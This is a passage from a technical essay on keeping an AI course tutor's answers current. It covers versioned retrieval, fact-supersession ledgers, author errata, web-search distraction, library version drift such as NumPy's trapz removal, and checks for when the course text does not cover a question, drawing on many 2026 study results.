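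The VersionRAG paper first reported 90% accuracy for its system and 58% for plain retrieval, on 100 questions. The revised version replaced that test with 869 questions about software. Across four language models, VersionRAG answered 84–94% of these correctly and plain retrieval 34–58%. On legislation, VersionRAG answered 68–75% correctly and plain retrieval 21–26%.

A simple filter provides most of the gain. With GPT-5.4-mini, plain retrieval scored 40.5%, while a filter that identified the document and version in the question and searched only passages with those labels scored 85.5%. The full system reached 94.4%, and its advantage over the filter came from questions about changes. A statement like "This setting was added in version 3.13" may not appear in any manual, because it describes a difference between two manuals. Without the stored descriptions of changes, the models usually guessed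 a version confidently instead of abstaining.

A textbook author should keep the old editions. When Huwiler and colleagues removed about three-quarters of the versions, the system named the exact version in which a change occurred for only 20% of questions, down from 82%. It still placed the change between the right surviving versions 85% of the time. The ARC-AGI-2 record has the same limit, since the surviving evidence places the end of the 3% figure somewhere between May and December 2025.

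A textbook differs from a software manual in two ways. A learner who asks for the best score doesn't name an edition, so the tutor needs a default, presumably the latest. The facts in one edition also go out of date at different times, so the textbook's author needs to date individual facts as well as editions. VersionRAG works with version numbers and doesn't support questions such as what was new in the third quarter of 2023.

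### Retiring one fact at a time

A supersession ledger stores such dates, which determine what the search may return. Yadav's system, MemStrata, breaks each fact into a subject, a relation and a value, for example (ARC-AGI-2, best score, 3%). When a new fact arrives with the same subject and relation but a different value, the program enters an end date for the old fact, links it to the new one and stops returning it. The rule uses neither a similarity threshold nor a language model. The old fact stays in the ledger, so a later program could use it to answer "What was the best score in May 2025?", although Yadav didn't test such questions.

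Yadav, whose company sells MemStrata, reports that it almost never serves superseded values, while ordinary RAG does so 15–40% of the time. The 15–40% figure comes from four tests of 20 to 30 artificial cases each, all answered by one small 7-billion-parameter model. Each case stored two sentences that were identical except for one value, with no wording to show which was newer. The figure applies when the model had to answer. When it could abstain, the rates were 5–30%, but it left many questions unanswered. The lowest rate when the model had to answer, 15%, was for software version numbers, where a model can guess that the higher number is newer. The same guess would work for ARC-AGI-2 scores but could fail for prices.

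The comparison also leaves out the easiest remedy, which is to label outdated facts. In an earlier test, some old facts had the label "[OUTDATED]", and removing it lowered the accuracy of retrieval with a re-ranker by 14 points. Yadav removed the label because it gave away the answer, but an author who wants the tutor to answer correctly has good reason to add it.

The supersession rule has two weaknesses that matter for a course. First, it depends on extracting the subject, relation and value correctly, which worked for about 97% of the artificial sentences but only about 44% of messier ones, though Yadav set the messier test aside as flawed. An author who fills in the ledger by hand avoids this problem. Second, the tests used the order in which facts arrived instead of their dates. If an author adds the 95.8% first and later loads the original ARC-AGI-2 paper, a program that goes by arrival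 order will replace the newer score with the older 3%. Comparing the dates on which the facts held would prevent this.

### Corrections from the author

A ledger can retire a fact only after someone supplies its replacement. The most controlled source of replacements is the course author, who can leave the book unchanged and add an errata layer, a set of short, dated corrections that the tutor searches along with the text. Each correction should point to the passage it replaces so that the program can remove that passage from the search index.

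This mostly takes the author's time. If a book has 150 statements that can go out of date and each takes five minutes to check, one round takes 12.5 hours. An author who teaches the course twice a year might manage two rounds, which would leave some scores months out of date. In return, the author controls everything the tutor treats as course material, including the notation and how much weight to give a new result. It is also clear who has to fix a wrong correction.

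### A corpus that collects new articles

Another approach is to have a program fetch new material from chosen sources. AISafety.info, a website where specialists and volunteers answer questions about the risks of advanced AI, designed its chatbot to be updated this way. markov (2023) announced the prototype that December in *AI Safety Chatbot*. The chatbot searches a collection of books, papers and blog posts about AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. The published copy of the collection, the *AI Alignment Research Dataset*, contains 14,271 documents. According to the announcement, a program would periodically fetch articles from trusted sources and add or update entries, so that the chatbot could "always" draw on newer information.

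The published copy of StampyAI's *alignment-research-dataset* has fallen behind. In an undated snapshot of its file list, the newest data files were nine months old, and some, including the blogs, were a year old. In a 2026 discussion under *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020*, someone who works on the dataset called the copy "out of date" and described themselves as "the main bottleneck" to updating it. The chatbot searches its own database, which may be newer. Even with automatic fetching, someone evidently still has to keep the pipeline running, and in a volunteer project that may depend on one person's spare time.

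Fetching new articles also leaves the old ones in place. The announcement describes a search by similarity of meaning, which will return both a 2021 article and a 2026 article that contradicts it unless the older one has been retired. A course author also loses some control, because new articles bring their own terms and emphasis, and at AISafety.info a separate process adds text from sources that users suggest. The author can take responsibility for the choice of sources, but not realistically for every passage in thousands of documents.

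AISafety.info has kept some control by putting human-written answers first. At launch, its chatbot always began with a generated answer and then recommended human-written ones as follow-ups. *How does the Stampy chatbot work?*, a later explanation on the site, describes a system that shows a human-written answer if one matches the question and generates an answer only if none does. A course could do the same with the questions learners ask most. Those answers would need validity records too, because otherwise an old human-written answer would take precedence over newer articles.

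### Searching the web for each question

Live web search requires the least work from the author, since the tutor looks up current information each time a learner asks a question. In *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*, Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave models 144 questions about fast-changing facts, taken from three existing tests, and found that search improved accuracy. GPT-5.4, the most accurate model, answered 48.6% correctly from memory and 70.1% with search. Gemini 3.1 Pro rose from 34.0% to 64.6%, and Claude Opus 4.6 from 26.4% to 49.3%.

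These questions were deliberately hard. Writers revised the largest group, 64 questions, until leading models failed them. The questions cover subjects such as sport, finance and politics, and only 21 concern 2026. A course tutor would get many easier questions, and newer models may do better, so the 70% figure doesn't predict how a tutor would perform in a classroom. The sources of the errors are more useful to know.

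For each wrong answer, Hu and colleagues checked whether the search had returned the page with the necessary information. They also had the model answer again from the right pages alone. If it succeeded but failed once they put the other search results back, they concluded that those results had distracted it. Among the failures they reviewed for GPT-5.4, 88.9% involved a fault in using the evidence and 27.8% a fault in finding it, with some involving both. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 100% and 23.1%. Finding a current page is therefore often not enough, because the model must also use it rather than the others.

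A second experiment tested which other pages cause the harm. The researchers gave GPT-5.4-mini a fixed set of documents for each question and varied the mix of misleading ones, while keeping their number and length similar.

| Documents given to GPT-5.4-mini | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Only the pages needed for the answer | 70.8% |
| With outdated pages | 64.6% |
| With outdated pages and pages on a similar but different matter | 55.6% |
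| With unreliable pages as well, web addresses visible | 43.1% |
| The same, web addresses hidden | 34.0% |

Outdated pages alone lowered accuracy by only about 6 points, so a ledger that retires old facts would solve only part of the problem on the open web. Newer pages on a slightly different matter can do more harm because they look like updates. For ARC-AGI-2, a tutor might find a recent score that a developer measured on the public puzzles and present it as the verified record. Land reports both kinds of score in one paper. The unreliable pages included old claims with fresh dates, which a program that sorts by date would also treat as current. Having a model first filter the documents for relevance and reliability raised accuracy from 43.1% to 57.6% when web addresses were visible, but slightly lowered accuracy when the only distractors were outdated pages.

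The choice of search tool also matters. GPT-5.4 scored 48.6% without search, 70.1% with OpenAI's own search, 41.0% with Tavily's and 36.1% with DuckDuckGo's. Adding a cheaper search service to a strong model could therefore make the tutor worse.

Search also raises the cost of every question. At high reasoning effort, GPT-5.4's tokens for the 144 questions cost $11.80 with search and $5.70 without, or about 8 cents and 4 cents per question. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, search raised the cost per question from about 3 cents to 49 cents. Hu and colleagues estimate search fees separately, at $50 for all the experiments. These costs are small for one learner but can add up in a course with thousands.

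The author gives up the most control here. Nobody connected with the course has approved the pages the tutor uses, and two learners who ask the same question a week apart may get answers from different pages. If one of them complains, the author may be unable to reproduce the answer. The university will still be responsible for mistakes in text it never saw, because it chose to give learners the tutor.

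For facts the course teaches or examines, it therefore makes more sense to use search on the author's side. Every month, a program can look up each perishable statement in the record and propose replacements with their sources. The author can approve or reject these before any learner sees them. At 8 cents a search, checking 150 statements would cost about $12 a month plus search fees. The author would mainly review statements that seem to have changed, and could add checks when learners report errors. None of these studies tested this arrangement, and it would miss any change that the search missed. But the author, who knows what each statement was supposed to measure, would handle the hardest step, which is choosing between conflicting pages.

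## Software courses, where the model's memory is also out of date

A tutor can use a validity record to check what is true today, but a learner's program has to run on the software the learner has installed. Programs rely on libraries, which are collections of ready-made functions. A library's maintainers change its interface, the function names and arguments that programs use to call it, from version to version. The book may therefore describe one version and the model's memory another, while the learner's computer has a third.

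NumPy, a widely used Python library for numerical work, is a small example. Through version 1.26, its function for the area under a curve was `numpy.trapz`. Version 2.0, released in June 2024, added `numpy.trapezoid` for the same job and deprecated `trapz`, which still worked, but the maintainers advised against using it and planned to remove it. They removed it in version 2.4, according to the NumPy release notes.

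| Function in the book | Function in the model's memory | Installed NumPy | Answer that serves the learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| `trapz` | `trapezoid` | 1.26 | `trapz`, because `trapezoid` doesn't exist there |
| `trapz` | Either | 2.0 to 2.3 | `trapezoid`; `trapz` runs too, but will fail after an upgrade |
| `trapz` | `trapezoid` | 2.4 | `trapezoid`, with a note that the book's name is out of date |
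| `trapz` | `trapz` | 2.4 | `trapezoid`, which the tutor has to find somewhere else |
| `trapezoid` | `trapz` | 2.4 | `trapezoid`, as in the book |
| `trapezoid` | Either | 1.26 | `trapz`, or an upgrade to the book's version |

The right answer depends on the installed version, so a tutor that always trusts the book, or always trusts the model, will get some of these wrong. If the computer has NumPy 1.26, for example, a model that "updates" the book's code breaks it. The learner can find the version by printing `numpy.__version__`, and version-aware retrieval can then search the matching documentation. A course can also hand out a file that pins (fixes) the version of each library. The learners' computers then match the book, and only the model's memory can differ. A pin can't last forever, though, because each version of a library supports only some versions of Python. NumPy's notes for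 version 2.5, published in June, list only Python 3.12 to 3.14 (NumPy, 2026).

Courses that call a commercial AI model over the internet can't pin it. *When the Model Retires* (2026) points out that every request fails once the provider shuts the model down. OpenAI scheduled six models, including GPT-4 and o3-mini, for shutdown on October 23, 2026. The Temperature exercise on Coursera also depended on a hosted model, which Microsoft was withdrawing.

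### Current documentation against an older memory

Ahmed and colleagues found that outdated documents misled models less often in software than in medicine. This resistance to documents can do harm when the document is current and the model's memory is old. In *When LLMs Lag Behind*, Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested that case by giving 11 models 270 changes to eight Python libraries for data science and machine learning. The changes came from versions released after December 2023, and the models' training data ended before then. The maintainers had deprecated or removed a function and recommended another in 45 cases, changed a function's name, arguments or return type in 128, and added a function in 97.

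For each change, the model had to write a short program that used the function correctly. One prompt contained only a note about the change, for instance that SciPy had dropped its `histogram` function and that programs should call NumPy's. A second prompt added the function's full documentation. The researchers then calculated two rates:

adoption rate = programs that adopt the change at least in part / all programs

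executable rate = programs that run without an error / programs that adopt the change

GPT-5 mini judged adoption and agreed with human judges on 91.4% of a sample of 1,000 programs. To measure execution, the researchers ran each program that adopted the change with the library version that introduced it. The two rates in the table are averages over models and kinds of change, while the last column counts all 2,970 programs together.

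| Prompt | Adoption rate | Executable rate | Adopted the change and ran |
|---|---|---|---|
| Note about the change | 74.6% | 42.6% | About 34% |
| Note and documentation | 92.9% | 66.4% | About 58% |
| The same, with reasoning and a self-check | About 95% | About 74% | About 67% |

Documentation made the largest difference. Asking the model to reason before writing added little. It helped more to have the model check its finished program for the old function, missing or invented arguments and invalid Python, and rewrite the program if it found any. Ashik and colleagues report a combined gain in executability of 11.33%, which is relative to the 66.4%, so it amounts to about 7.5 percentage points.

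Modified functions were the hardest, with an executable rate of only 58.2% even with documentation. The researchers suggest that a small change to a familiar function conflicts more with the model's memory than a new function does. GPT-4o mini's rate on modified functions fell from 78% to 70% when documentation was added. When given the documentation for `numpy.unique_values`, new in NumPy 2.0, the same model still called the older `numpy.unique`.

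The models in this study were old by 2026, and many were small. Under the best prompt, 781 programs adopted the change but failed to run, and almost half of those failures were unrelated to it. Many were syntax errors, which a current model makes far less often. The benefit of documentation probably carries over to newer models better than the failure rates do.

### Where newer models stand

The best-known earlier test, *GitChameleon 2.0* (Misra, Islah and colleagues, 2025), had models write code for a stated library version without giving them its documentation. Its 328 Python problems cover changes in 26 libraries between 2014 and 2023. Most of the models had probably seen the relevant versions in training, so the difficulty was in not confusing one version with another. The largest commercial models of the time, including o1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, solved about 48–51% of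 the problems.

Newer models know much more. Cipollone, Titov and colleagues (2026), in *LibEvoBench*, tested them without tools on 29 versions of PyTorch, NumPy and SciPy. They compared stable functions, whose interface was the same in every version covered, with evolving ones, which maintainers had added, removed or changed. On a scale of 0 to 100, GPT-5.5 scored 92.3 on stable functions and 86.1 on evolving ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 89.3 and 82.4, and Gemini 3 Flash 87.8 and 78.5. So a gap remained in the first half of 2026, and extra reasoning time didn't close it in the three models that the researchers retested. These scores combine naming the right function with recalling its arguments, so they can't be compared directly with the 50% success rate on GitChameleon's problems. The test also predates GPT-6.

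Telling the model which version to write for brought no gain in this test. Cipollone and colleagues also found that models seldom named a function that existed only in another version of the library. More often they invented a name, which fails when the program runs, or used a familiar function that worked in most versions but was the wrong one. A tutor that consults documentation only when the model seems unsure may miss the second kind of error, because the code still runs and gives no sign that anything needs looking up. The tutor should therefore retrieve the documentation for every question that involves a library.

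Le-Anh, Hai and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Repository Boundaries*, ran 316 tasks with both older and newer library versions. Without information about the libraries, the open model Kimi-K2.5 solved 41.4% of the tasks with the newer versions and 31.5% with the older ones. Naming the versions raised these figures slightly, to 44.3% and 35.3%. Compared with giving no library information, retrieving documentation lowered the figure for newer versions to 40.4% but raised the figure for older ones to 35.6%. The best method retrieved parts of the installed libraries' source code, which always matches the learner's version, and solved 46.3% and 37.7%. These results suggest that pinning an old version makes the tutor less accurate, whereas Cipollone and colleagues found the largest gaps in the newest versions. The two studies used different tasks, and neither settles whether older or newer versions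 are harder.

Documentation matters most for software newer than the model. In *Closing the knowledge gap with agent skills*, Google engineers Schmid and McDonald (2026) note that Google's models don't know about themselves when they are trained. Google's remedy is a "skill", a package of current instructions and sample code that a coding agent can load. According to The Decoder's *Google's new Gemini API Agent Skill patches the knowledge gap*, the skill raised Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's score on 117 coding tasks from 28.2% to 96.6%. Google was testing its own product, but the size of the gain suggests that a strong recent model can follow good documentation closely.

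Gemini 3.5 Flash, a later model, depended less on the skill. It scored over 70% without it but still needed it to reach 90%, according to Conffab's *Building SDKs in the Agentic Era*, a summary of a conference talk. The speaker also warned that skills go out of date and that the tool for updating them gives no automatic alert. A course that relies on a skill therefore has to maintain it as well as the course text.

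### Deprecated functions and old versions in working code

A program can pass all its tests and still use a deprecated library function. *Environment-Aware Code Generation* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens by scoring the same programs in two ways. Lenient scoring accepts any program that passes its tests, while strict scoring also rejects programs that use deprecated functions.

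On 82 tasks that called for new code, Llama 3.1 8B wrote 25 whole programs that worked (30.49%, the lenient score), but 7 of them used something deprecated, which left 18 (21.95%) under strict scoring. When the model had to adapt an existing program to different library versions, 53 programs worked and 18 of those used something deprecated, perhaps because the old calls were already in the program it started from. Retrieving documentation reduced the deprecated share in new code to 3 of 23 working programs, but not in adapted code, where it was 19 of 55. These shares come from one small model and 82 tasks, so they are weak evidence about current tutors. But because a working program can still use deprecated code, a builder who counts only passing programs will overestimate how current the tutor's code is.

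Learners also need to know which version of a library to install, and models are poor at choosing one. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies*, gave ten models 1,000 programming tasks from Stack Overflow. The versions they chose clustered around releases from 9 to 31 months before each model's training data ended. When the models wrote versions in comments beside the code, only 20–63% of the results passed a basic compatibility check, depending on the model. Most failures happened because the chosen version wouldn't install. On recent versions of Python, compatibility fell by more than 50 percentage points for some models.

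Asking for safe versions in the prompt made no meaningful difference, but giving the model version numbers from an outside source substantially reduced both security and compatibility problems. A tutor should therefore take version numbers from the course's pinned file, never from the model's memory.

### From a question to a failed run and a repair

NumPy's area function shows how a tutor might recover from an outdated passage. An ROC curve plots the share of real cases a classifier catches against its rate of false alarms, and the area under the curve is a common measure of the classifier's quality. A learner has three points on the curve, (0, 0), (0.5, 0.8) and (1, 1), and asks how to compute the area in Python. The imaginary textbook of May 2025 uses `np.trapz`, where `np` is the usual abbreviation for NumPy.

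1. The search finds the book's passage, and the tutor answers `np.trapz(y, x)` with a correct citation.
2. The learner runs it on NumPy 2.4. Python stops with an AttributeError, the error for a name that doesn't exist in the library.
3. The learner pastes the error into the chat, and the tutor asks for the NumPy version or reads it from the course's pinned file.
4. The tutor searches the release notes for that version, which list `trapz` as removed and give `numpy.trapezoid` as a replacement.
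5. The learner runs `np.trapezoid(y, x)` and gets 0.65.

The learner can check the result by hand, because the function adds up the areas of the trapezoids between neighbouring points:

area = Σ (xᵢ₊₁ − xᵢ) · (yᵢ + yᵢ₊₁) / 2 = 0.5 · 0.8/2 + 0.5 · 1.8/2 = 0.20 + 0.45 = 0.65.

The author can then add a dated correction with the version numbers: `trapz` works up to 2.3, and `trapezoid` works from 2.0. Otherwise the next learner will get the same failing code.

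The tutor needs the release notes in step 4 because an error identifies the missing name but doesn't always give its replacement. If a library's notes are poor, the tutor can read the installed source code instead. In one of Le-Anh and colleagues' tasks, a model without access to the library wrote the argument `base_url`, and the program crashed because the installed library spelled it `baseurl`. A model that received the source code used the correct spelling.

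Misra and colleagues found that models wrote better programs when they were given the error from a failed visible test and allowed to try again. Gemini 2.5 Pro's success on separate, hidden tests rose from 50.0% to 61.3%, and GPT-4.1-mini's from 44.2% to 68.0%. But someone had written the visible tests in advance. A learner's own question usually comes without a test, so a tutor would get feedback only when the program crashed.

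A tutor could also run its code in a sandbox, an isolated environment where faulty code can do no damage, before showing it to the learner. The sandbox needs the same library versions as the learner's computer. Otherwise, code that uses `np.trapz` could run in a sandbox with NumPy 2.3 and then fail on the learner's computer.

### What a successful run misses

On NumPy 2.3, the book's code prints 0.65 and a warning that `trapz` is deprecated. Python hides such warnings by default when they arise inside an imported file, so the learner may never see it. A builder can make Python treat them as errors with the option `-W error::DeprecationWarning`, which brings an ordinary run close to strict scoring. The option also stops the run on warnings from other people's libraries, and it can't detect a deprecation that exists only in the documentation.

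Some changes produce no warning. Books often show the limits of computer arithmetic by adding 0.1 ten times. Python's `sum` function used to return 0.9999999999999999 for this, but since Python 3.12 it has been more accurate and returns 1.0. The learner's program still runs, but its output no longer matches the book's explanation.

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Accepted but Wrong*, studied how often repairs with silent errors of this kind pass a check. They built tasks around 60 documented changes in Python, the JavaScript system Node.js and the database SQLite, and gave each program a menu of possible code fragments so that they could test every possible repair. To pass the check, a repaired program had to run cleanly and its output had to meet the task's requirements. With only typical inputs, the check approved 41.0% of the wrong repairs. Adding one input, chosen from the release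 note to test the change, cut that to 6.5%.

For `sum`, a typical input might be 1.0 and 2.0, which add up to 3.0 in any version. Summing ten copies of 0.1 would reveal the change. An author who records an interface change could write one such input at the same time, and a model may be able to help. When GPT-5.6-luna, a low-cost commercial model, wrote up to three inputs from the release note and the task's requirements, the check approved 7.0% of wrong repairs.

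The gain was less reliable when models wrote whole programs instead of choosing from a menu. Among wrong programs that ran cleanly, the extra input cut the share approved from 51.7% to 11.4% for the open model gpt-oss-20b, but only from 71.3% to 48.1% for GPT-5.6-luna. The stronger model's mistakes were harder to catch. It also made few of them, so Chen, Zhu and colleagues treat its result as descriptive.

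Tests won't expose outdated advice if the code still does what it should. Google warns that coding agents often suggest its older library `google-generativeai` when developers should now use `google-genai`. A program written with the old library may return the right answer for as long as the service accepts it. Tests can also miss security problems. Wang and colleagues found that, among tasks for which models specified library versions, 37–56% included at least one version with a publicly known vulnerability, depending on the model. To catch both problems, the tutor has to compare the program with current recommendations and security notices.

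## Questions the book does not answer, or answers only in part

The tutor's search gives little sign when a question falls outside the book. Outdated code, by contrast, often fails when the learner runs it, and the error message prompts a repair. The imaginary textbook dates from May 2025, ten months before the full launch of ARC-AGI-3, so the tutor should tell a learner who asks about that test that the book doesn't cover it.

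### Why the search nearly always finds something

A similarity search for a question about ARC-AGI-3 will return the book's closest passages, probably those on ARC-AGI-2, even if they don't answer it. *Semantically Similar, Yet Not Answerable* (2026) uses the term "semantic-answerability gap" for the difference between resembling a question and answering it. The paper studies this gap using similar-looking tables, only one of which contains the answer.

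The obvious remedy is to discard passages below a minimum similarity score. *GuidedRAG* (2026) tested this with 540 questions about things not in the collection. At a cut-off of 0.83, two search methods kept most of the passages they found for answerable questions, but also 19–28% of those for the unanswerable ones. At those rates, a tutor that fetches five passages per question would keep about one per unanswerable question on average, which is enough to write an answer from. A higher cut-off removes more of these passages, but also more of the useful ones.

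An exact word search returns nothing when a term is absent from the book, as "ARC-AGI-3" is. *Beyond Top-K* (2026) compared several systems on 51 questions about a document that had no answer to five of them. The system that used embedding search answered four of those five. One built on grep, a program that finds exact strings, abstained on all five and on none of the other 46. Five questions are too few to give a reliable rate, and an exact search misses passages that use other words. But it is an easy extra check for the name of a test, a model or a function.

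Irrelevant passages also make a model more likely to answer. *A Locally Deployed RAG-Based Academic Advising System for Course Selection* (Li and Iwata, 2026) describes Syllabot, which advises students from the syllabuses of 97 courses at a Japanese university. Without any syllabus text, its small model (7 billion parameters) refused 70 of 75 questions that could be answered from the syllabuses. Li and Iwata then asked it 25 questions that couldn't be answered from the syllabuses and gave it more and more passages. It generally refused less often as the number of passages rose, although none of them contained an answer. Li and Iwata suggest that passages superficially related to the question made a plausible answer easier to write.

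A builder who has the tutor retrieve more passages, to avoid missing the right one, may get more invented answers to questions the book doesn't answer. For example, if a student asks about the successor to ARC-AGI-2, the page on ARC-AGI-2 gives the model the vocabulary, the puzzle format and a plausible idea of what a successor might look like, which is most of what it needs to extrapolate convincingly.

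### Sufficient context

The tutor needs context that is sufficient to answer a question, which is a stricter requirement than relevance. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proposes a definition in which context is sufficient if and only if some answer to the question is plausible given the information in that context. If the question is which country Ali lives in, "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient, because there is a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille makes it sufficient.

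A program can apply the definition of sufficient context while the learner waits, because it doesn't require knowing the right answer. Gemini 1.5 Pro, given instructions and one example, matched human labels on 93% of 115 difficult cases. But context can be sufficient without being true. The book's sentence that the best AI systems score 3% on ARC-AGI-2 is sufficient context for a question about the best score. A sufficiency check can therefore detect questions the book doesn't cover, but not passages that are out of date.

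Joren and colleagues used the label to sort about 1,450 questions from three public test sets, then tested leading 2024 models on them. When the context was insufficient, the models often gave a wrong answer when they should have abstained. They also abstained less often overall when given retrieved passages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained on 84.1% of questions without passages and 52% with them, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's rate fell from 100% to 18.6%. Part of that drop is welcome, since the passages answered many of the questions, but wrong answers outnumbered abstentions in many of the comparisons even when the context was sufficient.

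The same models answered 35–62% of the questions with insufficient context correctly. Some were yes-or-no questions, which a guess gets right half the time. In other cases the model had learned the answer in training, or had learned part of it and found the rest in the passages. A tutor that abstains whenever the context is insufficient would lose all of these correct answers. Joren and colleagues instead combined the sufficiency label with the model's own estimate of how likely it was to be right, and had the model abstain when the combined score was low. This raised the share of correct answers among the questions the models still answered by up to 2–10%, depending on the model. The proportions will have changed since 2024, but the distinction between sufficient and insufficient context is still useful.

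### Questions covered in part

The sufficiency label has only two values, so the question comparing ARC-AGI-2 with ARC-AGI-3 gets the same label as a question about ARC-AGI-3 alone. A tutor that acts on the label would withhold what it could have said about ARC-AGI-2.

Mohammadi (2026), in *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, scored each part of a question separately in a small pilot dated November 2026. Each of five scenarios had a three-part question on a subject such as visas, university admission or automated job applications. The model received reference material that covered one, two or all three parts. There were 30 cases, with 50 covered parts and 40 uncovered parts. Much of the partial material made it easy to infer too much. In one case, the material stated that visa applicants must pay a health surcharge and that their families have the same entitlement as they do, but not what the payment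 buys, so the model could easily conclude without support that healthcare is free for the whole family.

Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.1 8B answered every case five times. The basic prompt only called the model an advisory assistant and gave it the material. A second version also told it to answer only from the material and to point out any part the material didn't cover. Claude Haiku 4.5 also judged the answers.

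| Result | Claude Haiku 4.5, basic | Claude Haiku 4.5, instructed | Llama 3.1 8B, basic | Llama 3.1 8B, instructed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported claim on an uncovered part | 71% | 0% | 90% | 6% |
| Unsupported claim added to a covered part | 25% | 2% | 26% | 8% |
| Covered part left unanswered | 0% | 0% | 1% | 7% |

By default, models freely fill gaps in the text they are given, but they mostly stop when the prompt tells them what to do about a gap. Happe and colleagues told their programming tutor to use only the knowledge base. They did not tell it what to do when the knowledge base doesn't cover something, though that instruction would be easy to add.

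After the instruction, most of the remaining errors were exaggerations. Where the material stated that many job sites prohibit bots, a model answered "No", and "most programmes require 6.5" became "the score needed is 6.5". The imaginary textbook might state that scores below 5% are generally too close to noise to mean much, and a tutor could turn this into "the 3% means nothing". Such an answer would still be based on a real page, so only checking each claim against the passage would reveal the change.

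The true rate of these exaggerations is uncertain. When Claude Sonnet 5.5 judged the same instructed answers, it found added claims in 17% of covered parts for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 19% for Llama, while the other judge had found 2% and 8%. Mohammadi wrote the cases, scoring rules and hand labels alone and tested only two models, so the pilot supports the broad pattern better than any single figure. For uncovered parts, the drop from 71% and 90% to almost nothing is too large for a change of judge to explain, since the instructed rates were still only 2% and 9% with the stricter judge.

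A builder who adjusts a tutor to raise its scores on common automatic measures may stop it from admitting when it doesn't know something. In Mohammadi's test, RAGAS, a widely used program for scoring faithfulness, counted "I don't have that information" as an unsupported statement. Li and Iwata point out that a measure of answer relevance can also give a correct "I do not know" a low score, because the reply doesn't resemble the question.

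### When the evidence is misleading instead of missing

An instruction to abstain works only if the model can tell that something is missing. In *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, Setiawan tested this in August 2026 with three small models of 3.8 to 8 billion parameters. The models were given 500 questions from each of two public sets, and saw the same question with different groups of five passages. One group contained the answer. Another contained only related passages without it. For the third, Setiawan replaced the right answer in one passage with a wrong one of the same kind, such as another singer's name, and added four passages without an answer. Setiawan could construct this third group for 532 of the 1,000 questions.

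When told to abstain if the context was insufficient, the models answered at most 1% of questions when the evidence was missing. When the evidence was misleading, they answered 41.6% on average, ranging from 13.6% to 74.3% depending on the model and question set. Of those answers, 63% repeated the planted error and 3% were correct. Setiawan also tried stronger methods. The table gives the share of questions the models answered, rightly or wrongly.

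| Method | Answered with good passages | Answered with a misleading passage |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction about abstaining | 91.7% | 58.2% |
| Abstain if the context is insufficient | 79.3% | 41.6% |
| The same, after reasoning step by step | 78.5% | 37.8% |
| Abstain if the model's answer from memory differs | 33.4% | 13.3% |
| Abstain if a passage contradicts the answer from memory | 54.7% | 14.0% |

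The last two methods also use the simple instruction, and they abstain whenever the model does. If the model answers, they have it answer again from memory, without the passages. They then abstain only if the two answers conflict and the model is fairly confident in the one from memory. These methods stop most of the misleading answers but also many good ones. Even the simple instruction alone removed 378 answers that the models had given with good passages, and 45.8% of those had been correct.

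The models were arguably doing what the instruction asked. A fluent passage with a wrong name in it is sufficient context, and a person who saw only that passage would have no reason to abstain. It is unclear how larger models would do on this exact test, but the larger models in earlier sections also followed false passages when told to give them priority. For a course text, an instruction to abstain therefore helps with questions about ARC-AGI-3, which the book doesn't mention, but does almost nothing about the 3%, which still needs a validity record.

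### Checking coverage before answering

A builder can take the decision away from the answering model and put a coverage check between the search and the answer. Faria, Moin and colleagues (2026), in *TeachMateGPT*, describe one in a tool that writes exam questions for science teachers in Bangladesh from a Class 8 textbook. The program extracts the set of concepts T from the teacher's request and looks for each of them in the retrieved evidence E:

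coverage = (number of concepts in T that E contains) / (number of concepts in T).

If coverage falls below a threshold, the tool writes nothing and asks the user for a more specific request. For a comparison of ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3, T has two concepts and the book contains one, so coverage is 1/2. A threshold of 0.6 would block the whole answer, and a threshold of 0.5 would allow all of it. A tutor would do better to pass the list of missing concepts to the model, which could then answer the covered part and name the concept the book lacks. The formula also counts concepts that the evidence merely mentions, so one footnote announcing ARC-AGI-3 would raise coverage to 1.

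Faria and colleagues ran 16 clear science requests through several versions of the tool.

| Search | Requests refused | Average coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding and keyword search together | 2 of 16 (12.5%) | 0.724 |
| Keyword search only | 3 of 16 (18.8%) | 0.682 |
| Embedding search only | 5 of 16 (31.3%) | 0.618 |
| Both searches, no coverage check | 0 of 16 | 0.649 |

The book and the requests were the same each time, so the combined search must have found enough evidence for at least three of the five requests that the embedding version refused. The embedding version refused those requests because its search was poor, not because the book lacked the material. A difference of three requests is weak evidence about refusal rates, and Faria and colleagues didn't determine which requests the tool should have refused. Syllabot, by comparison, leaves refusal to its model, so Li and Iwata's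 25 questions measure what happens without a separate check.

A tutor is especially likely to conclude wrongly that the book lacks a passage when the student asks for a comparison. *A didactical-driven teacher assistant for a dimensional modeling course* (Brisson, Segarra and Smits, 2026) reports on 195 messages from 24 students in a database design course. The teacher had divided the course text into labelled passages, including definitions, explanations and comparisons. Plain similarity search put the required kind of passage among its top 15 results for 89.1% of definition requests, but for only 14.3% of comparisons (3 of 21). A passage about one concept can resemble the question as closely as a passage comparing two. The paper's system avoids this by identifying the concepts first and then fetching passages by label.

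That identification step can also be too strict. A rule-based version, which looked for set words and phrases, failed to classify 133 of the 195 messages. It correctly rejected 37 of those, which were social or out of scope, but the other 96 were questions about the course. Brisson and colleagues pass messages the rules can't classify to a language model. A tutor that instead treated them all as questions the book doesn't cover would have refused most of the class's questions.

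Learners could also choose the topic. *GuidedRAG* searches only the passages tagged with a topic that the user selects, so a topic with no passages gives an empty result before the model writes anything. In a course, a menu made from the book's index would show that ARC-AGI-3 isn't there. Letting a program choose is less safe, because the best automatic tagger in that study identified the right topic only 56.8% of the time.

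### The case against strict refusal

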